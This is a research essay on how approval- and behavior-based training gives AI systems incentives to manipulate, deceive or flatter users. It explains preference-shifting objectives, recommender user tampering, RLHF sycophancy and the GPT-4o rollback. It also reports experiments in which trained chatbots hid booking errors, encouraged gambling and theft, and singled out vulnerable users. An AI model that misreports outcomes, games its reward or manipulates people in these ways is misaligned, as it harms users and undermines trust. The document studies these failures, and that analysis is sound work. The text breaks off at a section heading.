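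### Tracing influence in a diagram

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues developed a way to find opportunities for influence by diagramming how the variables in a training setup affect one another. In these causal influence diagrams, a square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and circles for the other variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second.

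The main example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. In the diagram of this system, one arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, because people click on things that interest them. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third runs from those opinions to the clicks. The posts can therefore raise clicks directly or by changing the user's opinions. The diagram also includes the user's original opinions, which affect both the later opinions and the information the system uses to choose posts.

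A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its effect on that variable makes a difference to its reward. To test for one, Everitt and colleagues imagine the system making its best decision, then replace the variable's value with the value it would have had after some other decision. Everything else stays the same. For opinions O, reward U and an alternative post d, there is an incentive if

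E[U with O as it would be after d] ≠ E[U]

They require this to hold for every optimal way of making the decision.

Suppose a political post makes a user angry, and she clicks on it 50% of the time when angry but only 20% of the time when calm. She clicks on a gardening post, which leaves her calm, 30% of the time. The political post therefore gets more clicks. If it left her as calm as the gardening post does, she would click on it 20% of the time. The other 30 percentage points come from making her angry, and without them the gardening post would get more clicks.

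Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if one can follow its arrows from the decision to the variable and on to the reward. The user's later opinions lie on such a path. Her original opinions affect what she clicks, but they don't lie on one because no post shown now can change them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that one way to break the path is to reward clicks predicted from a separate model of her original tastes.

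*MONA* (2025) applies the test to a system that makes a series of decisions, where each added step creates more paths. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each decision a control incentive on every later state and reward. When training scores each decision by itself, the incentive covers only the state and rewards that immediately follow.

### When the person's preferences change

The diagram shows whether changing someone could increase the model's reward, but not whose preferences should decide if the change is good. Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process, with states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward function change. In its dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, the reward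 depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, as well as on the situation and the action. This cognitive state covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it.

In their central example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes such material and rates the first exposure at −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one at +100. Over H steps, continual exposure yields

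−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

which is positive once H exceeds 2. Doing nothing earns 10 points a step as long as Bob keeps his original views. Over two steps, influencing him earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. If the process has no end and later rewards shrink by a fixed factor at each step, influence wins whenever that factor is above 0.55. Developers commonly use factors well above that.

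Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for settings with two possible sets of preferences, no randomness and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, then over a long enough time span every optimal strategy includes making the change. This holds however large the initial loss of reward is, because the lasting gain eventually outweighs it.

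Shortening the time span only partly solves the problem. It rules out influence that takes many steps and makes influence less worthwhile when it requires giving up reward, but it can also leave long-term harm out of account. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while a system that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer time spans partly for this reason. They also constructed a case in which influencing someone is the best strategy over 6 to 15 steps, but not over shorter or longer spans.

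Recommender systems have been moving toward optimizing engagement over longer periods. *RecoMind* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to optimize a user's whole session rather than the next action. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) aims to improve retention, using what people do soon after a recommendation as an early sign of whether they will keep coming back. Both papers give the harm from optimizing immediate engagement as a reason for this change. A longer period should reduce that harm, but it also gives the system more opportunity to earn reward by changing what people want.

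### Whose preferences should count

Recommender systems that add up clicks come close to what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time objective, which rewards each step according to the person's preferences at that step. This objective favors turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he approves once his preferences have changed, even though always using what a person wants now sounds respectful.

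The obvious alternative is to judge every step by Bob's initial preferences. Under this initial-preference objective, the system leaves Bob alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the system's best strategy is to keep feeding him conspiracy theories and to draw him back in if he starts to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his preferences again from time to time may not help, because the system's influence keeps his answer the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern that personalized assistants could hold people to old preferences while they and their society change.

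An objective based on someone's initial preferences can also reward changing them into a person who is worse off. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek badly wants to be a poet, even at the expense of his happiness. An AI assistant scores best under this objective by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there. Derek then hates the life and rates every further step at −10, but the objective gives his new opinion no weight.

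Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The table gives each one's best strategy for Bob when there are several steps ahead.

| Objective | What determines the reward | Best strategy for Bob | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His preferences at each step | Influence him | Favors changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final | The preferences he ends up with | Influence him | Ignores every earlier objection |
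| Initial | The preferences he starts with | Leave him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Locks in old preferences; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | The preferences he would have had at each step without the system | Leave him alone | Cannot help people to better preferences; still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | His preferences at each step, with a ban on altering how they develop | Leave him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |
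| Myopic | His preferences now, one step at a time | Leave him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Still favors clickbait; makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set they choose | Someone has to decide which preferences are correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences he could come to have; none may rate the outcome below inaction | Leave him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

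ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) is the most cautious attempt to allow good influence. It permits a change only if the person would endorse the system's behavior both before and after. That might work well for a tutor whose students are glad to learn and remain glad afterwards, but in Bob's case the system could only do nothing, because his two selves disagree about every other option.

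The example of Diana shows that some of these flaws are harder to avoid than they look. She is lying on the sofa scrolling through her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that takes only those numbers as input can recommend both. To treat them differently, developers have to judge which changes are legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more broadly that matching people's current preferences is too narrow a goal, and that developers also need to measure and govern how AI systems shape preferences over time.

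A defender of the real-time objective could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes one can add up his ratings over time, counting a point from his later self as much as a point from his earlier self. The earlier Bob could rate exposure at minus a million to prevent the change, but the later Bob could raise his own rating in response, and the model gives no rule for choosing between their ratings. This is a good answer to the claim that the totals settle whether Bob is better off, but it does not show how often such conflicts arise, because the examples are small and Carroll and colleagues designed them to expose a failure in each objective.

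### Learners that find the influence

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learner would find a way to increase its reward by changing people's views. Their simulated recommender made 30 suggestions to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the other two. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make users more partisan, an assumption that some studies of social media support.

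The recommender first inferred a left-wing user's politics. In roughly the second quarter of the session, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked on, and then it gained clicks from the user's stronger taste for left-wing ones. Each right-wing article lowered the expected number of clicks by about 0.3, so seven or eight of them lowered it by a little over two. The simulation capped the chance of a click at 75%, so the remaining 15 suggestions could gain at most about five clicks. The strategy appeared for every type of user except the centrist.

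Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple learning algorithm because it provably finds the best strategy given enough training. Their result therefore confirms that influencing users was the best strategy in this small world, but it is weaker evidence about whether a large commercial system would discover that strategy. They make the same distinction, calling user tampering "learnable" if influencing users' interests would raise the expected reward. A system "exploits" user tampering only if the system makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations don't change users' interests.

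Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training on immediate rewards doesn't always prevent such long-term strategies. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users' interests or driving some users away. The paper calls an incentive to do this hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. It investigates what would reveal such an incentive, leading the learner to act on it.

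One test was a game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point at the next step. A learner trained only on the current reward should never cooperate, and plain versions of such learners behaved as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each still learned from immediate rewards, but the selection between them favored those whose earlier cooperation had left them in a better position.

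Some short-sighted learners cooperated even without this outer loop of selection. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, the learner settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so one cooperative move usually followed another, and the learner credited the present move with a benefit that the previous move had caused.

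Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose goal was to predict which article a user would click. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. The researchers built the simulation so that users could change. The experiment shows that selection can increase that change even when the stated goal is only accurate prediction.

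A company could create the same kind of outer loop through A/B tests. It might train each version of a chatbot on users' immediate reactions and then keep whichever version retains the most people after a month. The company would then be selecting for monthly retention even though it never trained any version on it.

### From an incentive to actual behavior

A diagram can show that influencing people might increase a model's reward, but not by how much. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't compare the strength of incentives and requires knowing what causes what. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that honest influence meets the test's criteria just as manipulation does. An assistant that earns its reward by telling a customer a true and relevant fact also earns it by influencing her beliefs.

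The test can also miss influence. Some of the advertising systems described earlier trained against a reward model instead of live customers, so a draft could not affect the reward by changing a customer's beliefs. But the reward model had learned which wording moved earlier customers, and training on it could favor that wording whether it had informed or misled them. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that can include such side effects. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal strategy changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with doing nothing.

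Sometimes a harmful strategy and a harmless one earn the same reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that earns a point whenever a user watches something. The user will watch whatever matches their taste, comedy or drama, and will also watch addictive content. If the system knows the user's taste, matching it and serving addictive content earn the same reward. If the system is unsure, addictive content earns more. For example, if it guesses the user's taste correctly 90% of the time, trying to match it earns 0.9 points on average, while addictive content still earns 1.

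Whether a model learns to influence people also depends on which outputs it produces during training, because training can reinforce only those outputs, and only if the reward arrives in time to be credited to them. A false claim about how many items are in stock takes one sentence, and the text a language model learned from contains many such claims. Changing someone's taste may take weeks of coordinated recommendations with no reward along the way, which random variation is unlikely to produce. Other things being equal, a model should therefore learn to influence a single choice or instill a belief well before it learns to change a lasting preference, even where changing the preference would earn more reward.

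## How approval-based training differs, and where it fails in the same way

Approval-based training gives a model less reason to pressure people, because a reader can give a manipulative reply a low score even if it works. But this training still rewards misleading the reader. Suppose a streaming service's assistant can give one of three replies to the customer who asks how to cancel. The figures are invented.

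| Reply | Rating from a reader who can't check the contract | Customers who stay |
|---|---|---|
| A: explains how to cancel | 4.5 out of 5 | 30% |
| B: says the people who make her favorite series are counting on her | 2.0 | 45% |
| C: says, falsely, that her contract forbids canceling this year | 4.6 | 60% |

Approval-based training favors A over B, while training on whether customers stay favors B. Once C is available, both methods favor it. Approval-based training does so because the reader likes C's definite answer, and training on whether customers stay does so because many customers stay, thinking they have to.

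Now suppose that some people know the contract. Readers who catch the lie rate C at 1.0, and customers who catch it cancel. If a share q of people catch it, the two scores for C become

average rating = 4.6 − 3.6q

customers who stay = 60% × (1 − q)

C's rating falls below A's once about 3% of readers catch the lie. C keeps more customers than B until 25% of customers catch it, and after that training on behavior favors B. A is never the best reply under the behavior-based reward, however many customers check, because it always keeps fewer customers than B. The 3% threshold is so low only because A and C started with nearly equal ratings. If readers who couldn't check gave the lie 5.0 and the honest answer 4.0, the lie would be rated higher until 25% of readers caught it.

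*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces failures like C to a weakness all rewards share. Any score is a simplified substitute for what people want, whether it comes from human raters, AI judges or automatic checks. This explains why both kinds of training favor C, but not why they treat B differently, which depends entirely on the source of the reward.

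*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found a similar conflict between honesty and sales. A model playing a salesperson talked with a simulated buyer for three rounds about a product with known limitations. Steering the model toward honesty lowered its sales score, while steering it the other way made it less honest but raised the score. The buyer was also a model, so the size of the effect may differ with people.

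### Who judges, and when

Ratings and behavior often agree. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more thumbs-down were less likely to come back. But in *PRISM-X* (2026), which tested personalized chatbots on people, stated preferences agreed with behavioral signals (which chatbot people spoke to first and how much they wrote) only about 30% to 39% of the time.

One reason for such gaps is that a rater may not be the person the reply is aimed at. A paid annotator can recognize reply B as a guilt trip because it is aimed at someone else. The customer feels the guilt, and if she gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, she judges the reply under its influence. In behavior-based training, the feedback always comes from the person the reply is aimed at, and a model that can tell which users are susceptible may learn to mislead only them.

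Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture but do not test that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone with a misconception may prefer a reply that agrees with it, while an independent rater is less likely to have the same misconception.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports some figures that fit the conjecture. The researchers subtracted the share of reply pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable reply from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was +23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. These datasets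 also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

People also usually reflect more when they approve an output than when they act, though a buyer may think about a purchase for days and a user may press the thumbs-up without finishing the answer.

Raters can object to a reply even if it succeeds in influencing someone. A customer who stays but is furious counts as much toward retention as one who stays happily, though their ratings would differ. Designers can make a behavioral reward account for some objections, as Cursor did by penalizing rejected code suggestions. But they have to anticipate how people will object, and a customer who feels guilty may not do anything the designers can log.

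Behavior is a better training signal than approval when the important facts come to light later. If the customer finds her real contract a week after reply C, a reward based on whether she is still subscribed after a month can reflect that discovery.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, made a broader case for approval in the 2010s. He imagined an AI system, Arthur, that works for a person called Hugh. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called this system approval-directed, in contrast to a goal-directed system, which chooses whatever will bring about a particular outcome.

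His case rests largely on what happens when designers make mistakes. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because people would fix it if they noticed. If Hugh rates Arthur's actions carelessly, Arthur will do mediocre work, but it has no reason to conceal this unless Hugh would approve of the concealment. Designers also have to decide less in advance. Hugh can approve changes to how Arthur reasons, or to who does the rating, while a system with a fixed goal would tend to resist changes to it.

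An approval-directed assistant would choose A, because it would expect someone who had studied the customer's contract to prefer that reply. It also wouldn't try to make that person easier to please next time. Arthur compares the ratings it expects for the actions available now, and does not plan how to raise later ratings. Scoring each decision separately, as in the MONA setup described earlier, gives much the same protection.

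The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, which rules out good plans that Hugh can't recognize. Christiano proposed starting with simple systems and simple overseers and making both more capable together.

Hugh also has to express degrees of approval. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh would have to rate even an unnecessary detour at about 0.99.

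An obvious objection is that a system that searches through enough actions will find one whose description misleads Hugh into approving it. Christiano's answer is that Hugh should be more capable than the process that proposes the actions. He also wanted Arthur to reason in steps Hugh would approve of, so that Arthur would not look for errors in Hugh's ratings. Ordinary RLHF falls well short of the approval Hugh would give if he thought about it. Annotators usually spend minutes on a judgment, may know less than the model does, and have no say over how the model arrives at its answer, yet training optimizes hard for whatever they score highly.

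### How training amplifies a bias toward agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this search makes a model more sycophantic. They use a narrow definition of sycophancy, which is agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply y by an amount that depends on its reward r(y):

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × r(y))

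Here k measures how hard training pushes toward reward. It is the inverse of the penalty weight β in the formula for Meta's ad-writing model.

Let p be the share of replies that agree with the false belief before training. Let M₁ be the average of exp(k × r) among the agreeing replies and M₀ the average among those that correct the user. Training then changes the share of agreeing replies by

p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀)

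Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correction, and k is 1. After training, it agrees about 40% of the time. If it had started at only 1%, it would end below 3%, so a model that reliably corrects the user is much harder to make sycophantic.

Small differences in reward matter if training optimizes for reward strongly enough. In the cancellation example, reply C's rating was only 0.1 points higher than A's. If a model initially gives A 98% of the time and C 2%, C's share rises to 5% when k is 10 and to 53% when k is 40.

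The difference in reward between an agreeing reply and a correction comes from the raters' choices. If they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Shapira and colleagues proved that, when the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, agreeing replies earn more on average if and only if the average of these log-odds is positive. Agreeing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still earn less on average. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so corrections earn more. A few cases in which raters strongly reject a false reply can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Average rewards determine whether training increases agreement only when optimization is weak. When it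 is strong, a handful of agreeing replies with very high rewards can reverse the result.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's wrong answer to factual questions, then generated 64 replies to each that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then optimized for approval by generating several replies from an ordinary model and keeping the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and less common on the rest.

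The preference for agreeable replies is weaker in the human data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable replies were in three datasets of human choices. In all three, the most common result was a tie, with the preferred reply no more or less agreeable than the other. Overall, people favored the more agreeable reply by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

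This weakens the claim that people simply like flattery, but it doesn't contradict the theory, because a preference that is small on average can still be strong on particular kinds of prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model can learn the wrong lesson from good ratings. If raters reward it for agreeing with users who are right, it may learn to agree with users in general.

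Human raters aren't the only source of inappropriate agreement. When the researchers trained a small model with an AI judge, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often if the judge's instructions stressed values like empathy and supportiveness than if they played those values down. Across 14 models, placing a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training.

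### Raters who can't check the answer

For a time, the best-known evidence that RLHF teaches models to deceive raters came from Wen, Zhong and colleagues in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

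After training, people approved of the models' work more often, but it was hardly any more correct. They also accepted more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

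The question-answering model got better at inventing evidence and at keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the setup, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models for the story questions had no access to the stories. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. In those cases it couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers against the story, so training could only make them sound more convincing.

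Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original setup it had stayed close to 50%. They did not rerun the tests with human evaluators, the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, although they found that the original setup had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. With the shortened stories and the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it also didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original effect.

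The 2024 result is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is better evidence about what training does when nobody can check the answer, which is the situation that makes reply C win. Commercial developers would try to avoid that situation for questions about a short story, but they may be unable to when a model does work its raters don't understand. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in a commercial product, because of feedback from users rather than annotators.

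### The GPT-4o rollback

The clearest commercial example is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI began releasing on April 24, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so it probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

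This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI presented its account as an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish results for a version without the thumbs-up reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the problem that reward caused.

User feedback also affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users and got good results from their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The experts' job was to compare the model with OpenAI's written principles, so their judgments were closer to the considered approval Christiano had in mind. OpenAI later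 called the decision wrong and said it would let such judgments block a release even when A/B tests look good.

Meta had similar trouble with thumbs-up data and with the heart reactions described earlier. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, both predictions broadly matched Meta's ordinary reward model on which chatbots were better. But they had several faults as rewards for reinforcement learning. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favored long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up, like a heart, at the end of a conversation. After an experiment failed, Meta stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies.

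### What behavior can reveal

Raters can miss a harm that is clear from their later behavior. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students with little machine learning experience fix faulty programs with help from two chatbots. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the sycophantic one, students followed more bad advice and got worse results. But they rated both chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

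A reward based on how well the students' programs worked would have favored the chatbot that corrected them, but a reward based on use might not have, because Bo and colleagues found that students relied on both chatbots about equally. So behavior is informative here only if the developer measures the result the user was trying to achieve.

Rating is also a behavior, and circumstances can shape it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. On some trials, the next page showed the reply they had rejected and told them they had picked it. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the reply they had rejected.

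The experiment shows that people can lose track of their reasons for a choice within seconds. It doesn't show that an AI model talked them into the choice, but a model might still learn to ask for a rating just after it has made the user laugh. Wu also found that bad labels are hard to notice afterwards, because swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

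Later outcomes can correct some of these errors. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants that know the features of three products when the customer doesn't. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television. Buying one is worth 1 to her, and buying one without 8K is worth −1. If the assistant convinces her that a television without 8K has a 90% chance of having it, she will expect the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rate the assistant highly. When she opens the box and finds that the television lacks 8K, she will value the purchase at −1.

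In the researchers' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator rates the assistant after seeing a simulated outcome. A language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, and finds out whether the product meets the customer's needs before rating the assistant. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant can't improve it by lying. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

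They trained copies of the same model with ratings from before or after the outcome, and tested both on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

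People could hardly tell the assistants apart when the conversation ended. With the model trained on immediate ratings, their first impressions did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase served them.

Hindsight ratings are still a form of approval, because someone judges the assistant, but they take into account what the person did and what came of it. They work best when the outcome is quick and easy to check, like a screen's resolution. They offer little protection against a preference shift. Bob, whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist in the earlier example, would look back and approve. Hindsight ratings would also miss the problem with reply C if the customer never found out what her contract said.

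Health apps probably offer the best case for using behavior directly. HeartSteps, a research app that encourages walking, decides several times a day whether to send its user a suggestion to be active. Its learning algorithm uses the number of steps the user takes in the next half hour as the reward. People install the app because they want to walk more, so the reward measures something they have chosen for themselves. The algorithm decides when to send suggestions that people have written, so it can't come up with guilt trips of its own. It also accounts for the possibility that too many suggestions will make users ignore later ones.

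Steps are still only a rough measure of health. A walk after a suggestion may replace one the user would have taken that evening, and a step count doesn't show whether she should have been resting an injury.

### No direct comparison

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, rewarding one based on raters' judgments and the other based on what people do, and then compare how often each manipulates people. No published experiment appears to have done this. The hindsight study has a similar design but compares two kinds of rating. Meta had predictors for both thumbs-up and continued conversation but did not report a comparison of how manipulative chatbots trained with each would be.

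*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes another near miss. The researchers trained a model with a reward based on either the outcome of a conversation or a grade for deception. Before this training, the model deceived the other party in 51% of cases where it had an incentive to. When the rewards favored the business's interests, neither clearly increased deception, although some estimates rose by up to 8 points. Training the model to imitate honest dialogues selected with the outcome reward cut the rate to 40%. The researchers caution that the null results apply only to the amount of training they used, so the results don't show that training harder for business outcomes would be harmless.

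## What language models learned when trained on simulated users, buyers and voters

Training a language model on real people's reactions as an experiment would be expensive and could hurt those people. Most experiments therefore use a second language model to simulate the user, buyer or voter, and its reactions supply the reward. Researchers can then see fairly easily how training on a given set of reactions changes the model, but not whether real people would react that way.

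### Four kinds of conversation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chatbot, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In each round, the chatbot held a fresh set of conversations, and a model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns from single outputs marked good or bad rather than from compared pairs. They repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

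| Setting | Situation | What raised the ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Support for the plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, talk the user out of the booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
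| Risky acts | A user is unsure whether to try something, such as smoking | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political view | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and told her how to hide it. Before training, the chatbot had behaved well in nearly all the settings, though it gave some bad advice on risky acts and already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The same pattern appeared in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

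The booking assistant had instructions to handle errors gracefully, along with a reminder that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. The model playing the user had instructions that the user disliked errors. A company might well write similar instructions, but these made it easy for the assistant to discover that it could hide errors. They don't explain the change in behavior, however, because the assistant had the same instructions before training and seldom lied.

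Most of these rewards were user feedback, a form of approval. Only in the setting about risky acts did the reward depend on what the user did. There, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the advice, and the simulation then determined by chance whether they did. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The reward was still a rating, but the chatbot could raise it by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful acts to make users happy so reliably.

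The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the chatbot learned to influence an immediate choice or belief and had no chance to change anyone's lasting preferences. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful than with shorter ones.

### Finding the vulnerable users

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then made most users prefer responsible advice and varied the share who did not. Each user had a short profile, like one a chatbot with memory might keep. The profiles of vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence.

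Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Some invented ratings show why this earns the most reward. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 8 and caution 3, and everyone else does the reverse. If a share p of users are vulnerable, the average ratings are

encouragement = 3 + 5p

caution = 8 − 5p

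When 2% of users are vulnerable, caution scores an average of 7.9 and encouragement 3.1, so a chatbot that treats everyone alike should be cautious. But if a certain phrase appears in the profiles of 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of the others, about 65% of the users with that phrase are vulnerable. Among all users with the phrase, encouragement averages 6.2 and caution 4.8. The chatbot therefore scores highest by encouraging users whose profiles contain the phrase and cautioning the rest. About a third of the users it encourages would have preferred caution.

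The cue doesn't have to describe a weakness. In one follow-up, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use that difference. In another, the researchers removed the profiles and gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half the users in these follow-ups were vulnerable, so the results don't show that such weak cues would be enough if only 2% were.

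For a real service, the number of vulnerable users probably matters more than their share. Two percent of a million users is 20,000 people, which gives a model plenty of examples to learn from.

### Why standard tests missed it

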